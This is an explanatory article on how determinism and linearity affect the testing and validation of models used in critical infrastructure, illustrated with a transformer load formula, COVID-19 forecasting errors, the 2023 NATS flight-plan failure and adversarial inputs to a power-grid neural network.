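# Predictability and validation of linear, non-linear and stochastic AI models in critical infrastructure

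## What do deterministic and linear mean?

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot easily do without, such as power grids, water works, railways, air traffic control and nuclear plants. These systems run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. OT includes pump controllers and the screens on which grid operators watch line voltages. Engineers have long used models in or alongside this equipment. A model here is any procedure that turns inputs, such as sensor readings, into an output, such as a forecast, an alarm or a command. The older models were mostly fixed rules and simple statistical formulas. Operators now also use neural networks, which compute their outputs through many arithmetic steps with settings learned from data. Some have begun to use language models, which are neural networks that produce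 text.

Someone has to check such a model before a plant relies on it. The difficulty of that check depends a good deal on whether the model always gives the same output for the same input (determinism) and how its output changes as its inputs change (linearity). People often confuse these two properties, using "deterministic" to mean "simple" and "AI" to mean "random". A small invented example shows why they are separate.

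Suppose a utility wants to forecast the load on the transformer that feeds a town. Its engineers use this formula:

load in MW = 20 + 1.2T + 0.5P − 0.8S

T is the temperature, from 0 to 40 °C. P is the previous day's load, from 20 to 80 MW. S is the output of local solar panels, from 0 to 15 MW, and is subtracted because the panels meet some of the town's demand, which reduces the load on the transformer. If the temperature is 30 °C, the previous day's load was 60 MW and solar output is 10 MW, the forecast is 20 + 36 + 30 − 8 = 78 MW.

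### Two separate distinctions

A model is deterministic if the same input and internal state always give the same output. Internal state is whatever the model stores between runs. For example, the utility's program might take only temperature and solar output as input and keep yesterday's load in memory. It could then forecast 78 MW for one day and 68 MW for another with identical weather, because the stored load was 60 MW in the first case and 40 MW in the second. The program is still deterministic, but an engineer whose log left out the stored load could not tell it from a random one.

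A stochastic (or non-deterministic) model can give different outputs for the same recorded input. Its designers may have intended this, or it may come from details of execution that nobody controls.

A linear model's output is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input. (Mathematicians call this "affine" and reserve "linear" for the case where the constant is zero, but most engineers call both linear.) In the transformer formula, one more degree always adds 1.2 MW, whether the temperature is 5 °C or 35 °C and whether it is sunny or cloudy.

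In a non-linear model, the effect of changing one input can depend on the value of that input and the values of the others. If air conditioners in the town start up at 25 °C, the engineers might add a term worth 2 MW for every degree above 25. One more degree then adds 1.2 MW below 25 °C and 3.2 MW above it. If the engineers instead add a term of 0.01 × T × P, the two inputs interact, and one more degree adds 1.4 MW after a quiet day of 20 MW and 2.0 MW after a busy day of 80 MW.

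A model can be deterministic or stochastic, and linear or non-linear, so there are four combinations. Infrastructure operators can encounter all of them.

| | Linear | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A linear regression forecast that outputs one number | A frozen neural network; ladder logic |
| Stochastic | A linear formula plus a randomly drawn term | A language model that samples its words |

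The transformer formula belongs in the top left. Adding a random term can move it to the bottom left. Statisticians add such terms because, as *Fitting Models to Data* (Gavin, 2026) notes, all measured data contain some measurement error and some natural variability. Whether the model becomes stochastic depends on how the program uses the term. If the program only reports a margin of error beside the forecast of 78 MW, the output is the same on every run and the model is still deterministic. If it draws a new random number on each run to simulate many possible days, the model is stochastic. With a normally distributed term that has a standard deviation of 3 MW, about 95% of runs on these inputs would fall between 72 and 84 MW. One more degree still shifts that whole range up by 1.2 MW, so the model is still linear.

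A frozen neural network, whose settings no longer change, is non-linear but deterministic (top right). Each of its units typically multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as replacing any negative result with zero. The air-conditioning term above works in the same way. A large network contains millions of these functions, but every step is ordinary arithmetic, so the same input gives the same output as long as the computer carries out the steps identically.

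Ladder logic belongs in the same cell. It is a graphical programming language for industrial controllers, modelled on old relay diagrams, in which each rung switches an output when certain conditions hold. For example, a rung might start a cooling fan if the transformer's oil is above 80 °C and the maintenance switch is off. The fan stays off as the oil warms from 40 °C to 79 °C, then starts once the temperature passes 80 °C. This response is highly non-linear, but plant electricians understand it easily.

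The language model in the bottom right computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually build in this randomness so that the same prompt does not always produce the same response, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies. Always taking the most probable word removes this deliberate randomness, but the output can still vary because of how the hardware executes the arithmetic. The model also remains non-linear.

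### Where each kind runs

CISA and its partners group AI by technique, so one of their categories can span several of these four cells. They begin with traditional statistical modelling, which assumes that relationships are linear or that linear models can approximate them. They also include automation that involves no learning, such as ladder logic and a class of safety instrumented systems, the equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. A fixed rule of this sort can also serve as a guard, a simpler, separately validated component that checks or limits a model's output and can switch to a fallback. They describe machine learning as able to handle non-linear interactions between variables. Their remaining categories are large language models and AI agents. Agents are programs that use other models to make decisions and start actions on their own. An agent's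 properties depend on its parts, so if one part is a language model that samples its words, the agent's actions can differ from run to run even when fixed rules govern everything else.

The agencies describe where these techniques run using the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, which mainly supply training data. Level 1 holds the local controllers, and some modern ones run small, already trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. Level 2 is local supervision, where models check control-system data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. Level 3 covers a whole site, where models predict maintenance needs from archived data or give operators recommendations. Predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business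 networks, where language models typically run, perhaps on data exported from the plant.

In the table, most of the models close to the machinery are in the deterministic row, and deliberate randomness is used mainly in office work. However, the table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how common each kind of model is in practice. The division between machinery and office work may also not last. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, lists real-time decision support among the areas where language models could help. This would include recommending actions in an emergency, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

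Different kinds of model can do the same job. ERCOT lists load forecasting as a possible use for linear regression, neural networks and several techniques in between. It forecasts battery charge and large flexible loads by averaging the results of seven kinds of machine-learning model, including decision trees, which work through a series of if-then questions. It uses another neural network to produce forecasts for some extreme weather conditions. Linear models are easy to follow, but ERCOT goes beyond them because it considers them unable to capture the non-linear patterns of a modern grid.

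### Some common confusions

Linear regression can produce a model that is non-linear in its inputs. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Linear Regression*, defines the method as regression that is linear in the unknown parameters, and includes fitting polynomials as well as lines. *Curve fitting A*, a tutorial on a University of Maryland site, lists the quadratic Y = a + bX + cX² among the equations that linear least squares can fit. Finding the coefficients a, b and c is a linear problem because they enter only as multipliers, but the model is non-linear in X because X is squared.

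For a town that heats in winter and cools in summer, a fit of this kind might give a load of 60 − 2T + 0.06T². Going from 5 to 6 °C then lowers the forecast by 1.34 MW, while going from 30 to 31 °C raises it by 1.66 MW. A vendor could truthfully call this linear regression, but it is non-linear in the sense that matters to a tester, who wants to know whether behaviour at one temperature carries over to another.

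Other model names are misleading in the same way. Logistic regression, which utilities can use to estimate whether equipment will soon fail, passes a linear combination of its inputs through an S-shaped curve, so its output is non-linear. A random forest combines many decision trees, each built from a randomly chosen part of the data. Once the trees are built, the same input always gives the same output.

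A deterministic model can still be unpredictable, if predictability means how well people can say in advance what a model will do on an input they have not tried. For example, the hash functions that computers use to check passwords turn each password into a string of scrambled characters. A hash function must produce the same string for the same password every time, or nobody could log in. Yet if one letter of the password changes, no one can say what the new string will be without running the function. A frozen neural network is seldom this unpredictable, but its repeatability is no evidence that it is more predictable than a hash function. The noisy transformer model is stochastic but fairly predictable, because anyone with the formula can calculate in advance a range that will contain about 95% of its outputs.

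Determinism does not make a model explainable. An engineer can trace every multiplication in a frozen network and still be unable to explain its output in a way an operator could use. CISA and its partners observe that deep-learning systems are often opaque, which makes them hard to audit.

A deterministic model can still be wrong. If a programmer types + 0.8S in place of − 0.8S, the forecast for the 30 °C day will be 94 MW instead of 78 MW every time the model runs. Errors in fixed rules can also go unnoticed. ERCOT has used a rule-based model to look for faulty prices in its electricity market, and reports that the process is prone to errors and that some problems could go undetected for over six months.

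*On the empirical and non-deterministic nature of AI systems*, by Cowan of the British bank NatWest, discusses what counts as evidence that a model is correct. A tax calculator can be checked against logical rules, but a trained fraud detector has to be judged statistically, by its performance on a representative sample of cases, even though many such detectors are fully deterministic when they run. Conversely, a program that estimates pi by random sampling gives varying answers, but it can be shown mathematically why the method works.

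Cowan's division also applies to the linear cell. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the transformer program multiplies the temperature by 1.2, but checking whether 1.2 is the right number requires data from the town.

### Frozen models and learning models

A frozen model differs from one that goes on learning while in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration first released in August 2024, calls the two "learned AI" and "learning AI" and wants separate methods of safety assurance for them. Its test is whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts in the operational environment. (The agency avoided the more familiar terms "off-line" and "on-line" learning because readers might think of the internet.)

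Suppose the transformer program refits its coefficients every night, and by Friday the 1.2 has become 1.3. The inputs that gave 78 MW on Monday now give 81 MW. The program may still technically be deterministic, since the coefficients have become part of its internal state, but Monday's tests covered a formula that is no longer in use. The new formula may be better or worse. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics, includes the roadmap's warning that learning AI can adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile.

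Freezing the model removes this problem, but a change in the plant's operating conditions can still make its forecasts inaccurate because past data no longer represent current conditions. This is known as distribution shift.

### Words for checking a model

Engineers verify a model or system by checking whether it meets its written specification, and validate it by checking whether it does what its users need in the conditions where it will run.

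Suppose the specification for the transformer program requires it to apply the formula, answer within one second and reject any temperature outside 0 to 40 °C. A tester can verify all of that in an afternoon. If a depot for electric buses then opens in the town and adds 12 MW to the load, the program still passes every test, but its forecast for the first day is 12 MW too low. From the second day on, the higher value of P makes up half of the gap, so the forecasts stay 6 MW too low. The program then fails validation because it no longer meets the need, even though it still meets its specification and passes verification.

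Both kinds of check need a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output for a given input. A pocket calculator is enough to check the formula's arithmetic. For the forecast, the oracle is the meter on the transformer, whose readings are available a day late and only for days that have happened. If the town has never had a sunless 40 °C day straight after a day of 80 MW, there is no meter reading for that case. Providing an oracle is harder for a language model that summarises an alarm log. Many different summaries would be acceptable, so the oracle is an experienced engineer who reads each one, and a second engineer may disagree with the first. Exhaustive testing, which means running every possible input (and every internal state or input sequence where these matter), would need an oracle for every case.

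Testers must also decide which inputs to try and whether to follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If the town has five days a year above 35 °C, they make up about 1.4% of all days. A tester who picks temperatures evenly between 0 and 40 °C will spend 12.5% of the tests on such days, so the measured error rate will differ from the one the utility sees in service. A tester who follows the profile will get a fairer estimate of everyday performance but will test a day above 35 °C only about once in 73 tests, and under this formula those days raise the load most.

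## Why are linear models and fixed rules easier to check?

Linear models and fixed rules are easier to check because a tester can run them on a few inputs, read the program, and determine what they will do on many inputs that nobody has tried. For a linear model, the reasoning is short enough to set out in full.

### What linearity gives a tester

A linear function of n inputs has n + 1 unknowns, the constant and one coefficient for each input. Each test supplies one equation, so n + 1 suitably chosen tests are enough to find them all. The simplest method is to run a baseline case and then change one input at a time. The transformer formula has three inputs (temperature T, the previous day's load P and solar output S), so a tester who does not know its coefficients needs four runs.

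| T (°C) | P (MW) | S (MW) | Output (MW) | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 30 | (baseline) |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 78 | +48 MW over 40 °C, or 1.2 per degree |
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 60 | +30 MW over 60 MW, or 0.5 per MW |
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 18 | −12 MW over 15 MW, or −0.8 per MW |

The previous day's load contributes 0.5 × 20 = 10 MW to the baseline, which leaves a constant of 20. The tester has recovered the formula 20 + 1.2T + 0.5P − 0.8S and can calculate the output for any other input.

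Four runs on sunless days would not determine the solar coefficient, however much the temperature varied. Spacing the test temperatures widely also helps if the program rounds its answers to the nearest megawatt. Rounding can shift the difference between two outputs by up to 1 MW. If the two temperatures are 40 degrees apart, the resulting error in the temperature coefficient is at most 0.025 MW per degree, but if they are one degree apart, it could be almost 1 MW per degree.

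The highest and lowest outputs are just as easy to find. Suppose each input can vary independently between two limits, so that the possible inputs fill a box. Raising the temperature always raises the forecast, whatever the other inputs are, so the highest forecast must occur at the highest temperature. The same reasoning puts P at its upper limit and S, which has a negative coefficient, at its lower limit. The extremes of a linear function over a box therefore lie at corners, and the signs of the coefficients show which corners. The highest forecast is 20 + 48 + 40 − 0 = 108 MW and the lowest is 20 + 0 + 10 − 12 = 18 MW. If the program ever produces 120 MW from valid inputs, something has broken. (These are limits on the forecast. The town itself may draw more than 108 MW.)

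Linearity also limits how far inaccurate sensors can move the forecast. If the three readings are wrong by amounts e₁, e₂ and e₃, the forecast is wrong by 1.2e₁ + 0.5e₂ − 0.8e₃, because the constant and the true values cancel. The effect is largest when all the errors move the forecast in the same direction, so it is at most the sum of each coefficient's size times the largest error in that input. Errors of up to one unit in every input can therefore move the forecast by at most 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.5 MW. This limit is the same on a cold day and a hot one. An engineer can also use it to decide where to spend money, since the thermometer accounts for nearly half of it.

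The limit holds only while the sensors stay within their stated errors. A thermometer stuck at 0 °C on a 40 °C day lowers the forecast by 48 MW, and the program accepts the reading because 0 °C is a valid temperature.

All three results also depend on knowing that the function is linear. Suppose the program contains the air-conditioning term from the previous section, which adds 2 MW for every degree above 25 °C. The second run in the table would then give 108 MW instead of 78 MW, and a tester who assumed linearity would calculate a temperature coefficient of 1.95. For a sunless 25 °C day after a load of 20 MW, the tester would expect 78.75 MW, but the program would produce 60 MW. A fifth run at that point would expose the mistake. But no number of successful runs can prove that a program is linear, because it might deviate from the formula between the tested points. Someone also has to read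 the code, which for a formula of this size means one line and the code around it.

### What the checks leave unproved

These checks verify the program, but the formula may still be wrong about the town.

In many places, electricity use rises in both hot and cold weather. The transformer formula has a single positive coefficient for temperature, so it lowers the forecast by 1.2 MW for each degree of cooling, down to freezing. For a sunless 0 °C day after a load of 70 MW, it forecasts 55 MW. If the town's electric heaters keep the load at 75 MW, the forecast is 20 MW too low. The program then fails validation in winter even though it has passed every test of its arithmetic.

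Refitting the coefficient to a whole year of data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the load follows the curve 60 − 2T + 0.06T² from the previous section and every temperature from 0 to 40 °C is equally common. The least-squares straight line is then 44 + 0.4T. It is 8 MW too high at 20 °C and 16 MW too low at both 0 °C and 40 °C. The largest errors occur at the coldest and hottest temperatures, where the load is highest and a low forecast does the most harm.

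Engineers can make the formula linear in its inputs by replacing temperature with the number of degrees below one threshold and the number above another. The tester can then use the same methods as before. But the thermometer measures only temperature, so the tester also has to check the conversion to these inputs, especially around the two thresholds.

A formula can also lack an input that matters. The transformer formula, for example, has no term for the day of the week. If Sunday's load is 12 MW below a working day's, the low value of P takes 6 MW off Monday's forecast, even though the offices reopen that day. A tester can find this flaw only by comparing the forecasts with meter readings and sorting the errors by day.

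Correlated inputs cause errors that are harder to detect, because the formula can fit all the past data and still be wrong. For example, hot days tend to be sunny. In an extreme case, the records might show solar output rising in exact proportion to temperature, from 0 MW at 0 °C to 15 MW at 40 °C. Then 1.2T − 0.8S would equal 0.9T on every recorded day, and a second formula, 20 + 0.9T + 0.5P, would fit the records exactly as well as the original. But on an overcast day at 40 °C, with no solar output and a previous load of 80 MW, the original gives 108 MW and the second gives 96 MW. Holding back part of the records as a test set won't show which formula is right, because the held-back days have the same correlation.

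Real data are rarely this extreme, but the same weakness appears in milder form whenever two inputs usually move together. Range checks can miss it because they test each input separately. A temperature of 40 °C and a solar output of zero are each within their permitted ranges, but the records may never have contained the two together.

Extrapolation means using a model beyond the conditions that its data covered. The transformer program rejects temperatures above 40 °C, but without that rule it would accept 48 °C and add another 9.6 MW to its 40 °C forecast. An operator could not tell from the result that no data supported it. Assuming that current conditions will last is also extrapolation, in this case over time. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes forecasts for France and Germany that combined a model of load patterns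 with an estimate of the general level of demand, held constant for a year. When the forecast began in spring 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdowns, the estimate was unrealistically low for much of the year because demand recovered.

### Load forecasting in spring 2020

The lockdowns are a well-measured example of distribution shift. Factories and offices closed within days, but the forecasting programs kept using the same calculations as before.

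In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied a generalised additive model, the type of model that EDF, the main French electricity provider, used as its lead forecasting tool. The model adds up separate effects such as temperature, time of year and recent load. Some of these effects are smooth curves, so the model is linear only in its coefficients. The researchers fitted it to data from 2012 to August 2019 and compared it with an ARIMA model, which is closer to linear in the sense used here because it forecasts from a weighted sum of past loads and past forecast errors.

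The additive model's forecasts were wrong by 1.39% on average from September 2019 to mid-March 2020, and by 4.83% in the first month of lockdown. The root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors, grew from 1,085 MW to 2,961 MW. These figures leave out any error in predicting the weather, because the researchers used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, ran a similar comparison for New York City. They tested three machine-learning models that forecast the next day's hourly load from the calendar, the weather and previous load. The errors of the neural network and the random forest nearly tripled.

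| Model | Average error before lockdown | Average error during lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| France, additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% |
| France, ARIMA | 4.10% | 5.44% |
| New York, neural network | 3.10% | 8.63% |
| New York, random forest | 2.84% | 8.20% |
| New York, support vector machine | 4.54% | 10.79% |

The French lockdown figures cover one month and the New York figures just over three, so the models can't be ranked from the table. Ruan and colleagues also didn't test a linear regression forecaster. The figures do show that the problem affected more than one kind of model. ARIMA's error rose the least, but ARIMA was already the less accurate of the two French models and remained so in the first month of lockdown.

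Checks on the inputs would have given little warning, because the date and the temperature were ordinary for the season. People had changed how they used electricity on such days, and none of the models had an input for that. When Ruan and colleagues added a linear regression correction that used data on people's movements from mobile devices, the neural network's error fell from 8.63% to 5.25%. Updating the original network with new observations had not helped; its error was 8.73%.

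The French team, Obst and colleagues, had more success with updating. They adjusted their model after each new reading and allowed for an abrupt change at the start of lockdown. This cut the first month's error from 4.83% to 2.73%. From mid-April to early June the error was 1.62%, close to its level before the pandemic, compared with 3.12% for the unadjusted model.

A correction that works for one shift in demand can fail at the next. A version of the model corrected with data from Italy, whose lockdown had begun a week earlier, did much better than the ordinary model on the first two days, with an error of 1,984 MW against 3,005 MW. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the corrected version's average error was 6.09%, almost twice that of the ordinary model.

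The model's simple structure made its errors easier to diagnose, though it did not prevent them. When the team retuned the model's coefficients, only those for the previous day's and previous week's loads changed much. The coefficient for Mondays fell sharply and the one for Saturdays rose. An engineer could see directly from these numbers that every day of the week had come to resemble a Saturday.

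### How engineers check fixed rules

Fixed rules are often highly non-linear, so the four-run method doesn't work on them. They are still easy to check because a rule usually divides its inputs into a few groups and treats all inputs in a group alike. The rule for the transformer's cooling fan, for example, treats 20 °C and 60 °C alike, so a tester doesn't need to try every temperature.

A decision table lists each combination of conditions with the action that should follow.

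| Oil above 80 °C? | Maintenance switch | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Off | Runs |
| Yes | On | Stays off |
| No | Off | Stays off |
| No | On | Stays off |

A reviewer can see that the table has exactly one answer for every case, and can judge whether each answer is sensible. In the second row, for example, the oil is hot but the fan is off because someone is working on it, so the plant may need an alarm. Testers then run each row and try temperatures below, at and above the 80 °C threshold, because programmers easily confuse "above 80" with "80 or above".

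Branch coverage measures the share of a program's branches that the tests have taken at least once. A branch is one of the routes the program can take at a decision. If the fan rule is a single if-statement, two tests give full coverage, one with the oil at 90 °C and one with it at 50 °C, both with the maintenance switch off. But if the programmer forgot the maintenance switch, the program would still pass both tests with full coverage. A coverage tool can't count branches that were never written, so only a comparison with the specification will reveal the omission.

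The third method, model checking, is useful when the controller stores information between runs. Suppose an engineer adds a second rule to stop the fan from repeatedly switching on and off around 80 °C: a running fan stops only when the oil falls below 70 °C. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but if the fan starts when the oil reaches 81 °C and an electrician then turns the maintenance switch on, the fan keeps turning. The first rule depends on the switch only when the fan is about to start, and the second doesn't depend on it at all.

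A model checker is a program that searches every state a finite description of the controller can reach. An engineer gives it a requirement, such as "the fan never runs while the maintenance switch is on", and it either confirms that the requirement always holds or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. Here it would produce the sequence above. It can check only the requirements that someone has written down, and its answer applies to the real controller only if the description is accurate.

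If there are only two rules, a careful electrician might find the same fault by reading them. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs that could interact, and some faults occur only when three or more rules apply at once. Each added yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of rows in a full decision table. Even if every rule in a program that size is readable, the program can behave in ways none of its authors expected.

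### The UK air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023

This happened to the software that processes flight plans for NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over the UK. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed an independent panel to investigate, and this account draws mainly on the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The software followed coded rules to find the part of each route that lay in UK airspace and pass it to controllers.

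At 08:32 on a busy public holiday, the software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had converted the plan to a standard format and added extra waypoints, the named positions that define a route. The software correctly identified the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, so the software accepted Deauville as the exit. But in that plan DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached the UK.

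The software now had a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It could not process this, so it raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and stopped in the same way. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This protected NATS against a broken machine but not against a mistake in the rules, because two copies of a deterministic program make the same mistake on the same input. Restarting the system didn't help because the plan remained at the front of the queue. Each time engineers restored the connection, the software received the plan again and stopped. They broke the cycle only after contacting the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, more than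 four hours into the incident.

In the meantime, staff had to enter flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour, compared with around 800 on a typical busy day. The panel received no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure. Flight restrictions lasted until 18:03, and the disruption affected over 700,000 passengers and others. The panel put the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

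NATS and its supplier argued that they could not reasonably have found the fault before the system went into service. According to NATS, six attributes of the flight plan had to coincide to trigger the fault, and testing every combination was not feasible. Its testers had instead used large volumes of past and simulated flight plans. Between September 2018 and the failure, the system processed over 15 million plans without causing a delay.

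The panel was more critical. The combination was rare, but the aviation industry knows about duplicate waypoint codes, and over 3,000 waypoints worldwide are thought to share a code with another. NATS had even described how to deal with duplicates in a design document, but the supplier missed that logic when writing the software. NATS acknowledged that it had not turned all the detailed steps in that document into formal requirements, and the formal tests concentrated on the overall output. A test written from the document would at least have drawn attention to duplicate codes. The panel recommended that NATS review its software assurance, whereas NATS's investigation had recommended only that it keep applying its existing design methods.

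The record of 15 million plans is also weaker evidence than it appears. In a July 2024 addendum, the CAA panel reported that NATS had since tested the original 2018 software on the same flight plan. That version also lacked the logic for duplicate waypoints, but a separate check detected that the result was nonsensical and sent the plan to staff for manual handling. NATS hadn't known that the check existed, and it was lost when the supplier rewrote much of the software in 2021 to accommodate a change in airspace. Some of the 15 million plans had therefore been processed by software that still had the check, so their success is little evidence of how reliable the later version was.

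Because the software was deterministic, investigators could give an old version the same flight plan and learn exactly what it would have done on the day. The error was easy to correct once engineers understood it, and NATS installed a permanent fix within 21 days.

The panel and NATS continued to disagree about whether one bad plan should have shut down the whole system. NATS argued that shutting down was the safest response because the software could not detect whether the problem affected one plan or many. The panel maintained that the system should have set aside the plan it could not process, for example by quarantining it. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the organisations concerned had completed all 34 of the review's recommendations or built them into their continuing work.

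## Why does non-linearity make tests less informative?

A passed test shows that a model gives an acceptable output for one input. To conclude anything about nearby inputs, a tester also has to know how fast the output can change. In a linear model the coefficients give this rate, and four runs are enough to measure them for the transformer formula. The rate in a non-linear model can vary from one input to another, and between two tested inputs it may be very different from what the test results suggest.

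### A spike between the test points

Many neural networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Three of them can defeat a test that looks thorough:

s(x) = (ReLU(x − 0.501) − 2ReLU(x − 0.505) + ReLU(x − 0.509)) / 0.004

Below 0.501 all three units output zero. At 0.501 the first unit switches on and s rises, reaching 1 at 0.505. There the second unit, with its factor of −2, turns the rise into an equally steep fall. At 0.509 the third unit cancels the remaining slope, so s stays at zero. A tester who tries 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, up to 1.00 gets zero all 101 times, because the whole spike lies between 0.50 and 0.51.

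Suppose the utility replaces its transformer formula with a network that computes the same formula plus 30 times this spike, where x is the temperature divided by 40. The test points are now 0.4 °C apart. The network agrees with the formula at 20.0 °C and 20.4 °C, but at 20.2 °C it is 30 MW too high. On a sunless day after a load of 60 MW, it forecasts 104 MW instead of 74 MW. A range check would not catch the error, since valid inputs can produce forecasts of up to 108 MW. A set of 100 random test temperatures would miss the spike about 45% of the time, since each has only a 0.8% chance of landing on it.

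The tester does not know how steep the function can be. A function's steepest slope is its Lipschitz constant, L, which Khedher, Awadid and colleagues (2024), in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, describe as a measure of how far the output can move when a disturbance of limited size hits the input. If s is zero at two points 0.01 apart, it cannot exceed 0.005L between them, because it has to climb from one point and come back down to the other. If L were at most 20, the 101 passed tests would prove that s never exceeds 0.1. But the spike has a slope of 250, so the same calculation allows an output of up to 1.25. To rule out errors above 0.1, the tester would need points 0.0008 apart, or 1,251 of them for a single input, and each additional input multiplies that number.

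The tests cannot establish L. The steepest slope between any two of the 101 test points is zero, but the network's output could still change steeply between neighbouring points. Someone has to calculate this limit on the slope from the network's weights.

Training could produce such a spike in a forecaster, although no engineer would put one there on purpose. Training adjusts the weights to fit the data, and if no training example falls between 0.501 and 0.509, a network with the spike fits exactly as well as one without it. It would take experiments to find out whether real networks contain anything similar.

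### How many pieces a ReLU network has

At any input, each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear as long as none of them switches. The spike function has four linear pieces, which meet at 0.501, 0.505 and 0.509. A network with several inputs divides its input space into linear regions in the same way, with boundaries wherever a unit switches. For a network with the transformer formula's three inputs, four well-chosen runs inside one region are enough to recover the formula for that region, but not for the neighbouring ones.

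*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the number of regions can grow very quickly with the number of layers. A single layer of 20 units with one input can produce at most 21 pieces. Stacking the units in layers allows many more, because each layer can fold its input, giving different values the same output. For example, as x goes from 0 to 1, the function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0, so 0.2 and 0.8 give the same output. The next layer therefore treats both inputs identically. If that layer is another copy of the same two units, the number of pieces doubles. Ten such layers also use 20 units, but they produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. A network with N units can have at most 2ᴺ regions, since each unit has two states.

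Trained networks seem to stay far below that ceiling. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that a network with N units, n inputs and random starting weights has about Nⁿ/n! regions on average, however the units are arranged in layers. They then tried to increase the number by training a 96-unit network to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task where extra regions help. The network began with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training multiplied that by a small factor at most. The ceiling for 96 units is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

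These experiments used small networks and simple tasks, and the proof covers trained networks only if their slopes and constants remain moderate. Even if the result holds more widely, it is of limited help to a tester, because the same estimate gives about 3 × 10²³ regions for 1,000 units and ten inputs. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), also found that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is inversely proportional to the number of units, again before training. A function with few regions can also have steep slopes, as the spike function does with only four.

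### Inputs that act together

Varying one input at a time is enough for a linear model, but a single ReLU can make that method fail.

Suppose the utility's network adds 3 × ReLU(T + P − 105) MW to the transformer formula, where T is the temperature in °C and P is the previous day's load in MW. The tester starts from a typical day of 20 °C after a load of 50 MW. Raising only the temperature to its maximum of 40 °C brings the sum of T and P to 90, and raising only the load to its maximum of 80 MW brings it to 100, so the new unit stays off in both tests. With both inputs at their maximum, the sum is 120 and the network adds 45 MW to the forecast. Raising one input at a time therefore misses the unit, even though it is on in about 5% of the possible combinations of temperature and load. These combinations are hot days after high-load days, when the transformer is closest to its limit.

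### Adversarial examples

The tester in these examples misses the fault by bad luck. By contrast, people find adversarial examples by searching for them. These are ordinary inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause large errors. Khedher and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, which require access to the whole model, from black-box attacks, which require only running the model and seeing its outputs.

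A common method of attack calculates how the model's error responds to each input, shifts every input slightly in the direction that makes the error larger, and repeats this a few times. The effects of these small shifts add up. Suppose a model has 100 inputs and its output moves by one unit for each unit of change in any of them. If every input changes by plus or minus 0.1 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 1. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change can move it by 10. Testing with random noise will therefore seldom come near the worst case.

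Linear models have the same weakness, but their worst case is the same for every starting point. In a non-linear model, the worst case changes with the starting point, so testers have to search for it again around each one.

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, ran such a search on a network with about 7.5 million adjustable weights. The network estimates the voltages and power flows in a small test grid with 14 buses (connection points) faster than software that solves the physical equations. Its mean squared error was 0.0003 on 48,600 training points. Parker used an optimisation program to look for inputs, within the grid's permitted ranges, where the network and the equations disagreed. On the 87 points it found, the mean squared error was 0.7, more than 2,000 times as high.

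Parker also looked for the smallest change to a training point that would hide a low voltage. Grid engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, and the lower limit here was 0.94. The program searched for cases in which the network predicted a voltage of at least 0.94 at a bus where the equations gave 0.90 or less. It found one in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing one or two inputs. In one case, changing the voltage at a single bus by 0.04 was enough. Other cases required changing four or six inputs at once, so a tester who varied one input at a time would miss them.

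The search had full access to the network, and Parker did not model an attacker. The results show that bad inputs exist inside the permitted ranges, but they don't measure how often a grid would encounter them. Many of these inputs lie near the lower voltage limit, and Parker suggests adding more training data there. The 26 failed attempts do not prove safety, because the program searches only locally and may miss a bad point.

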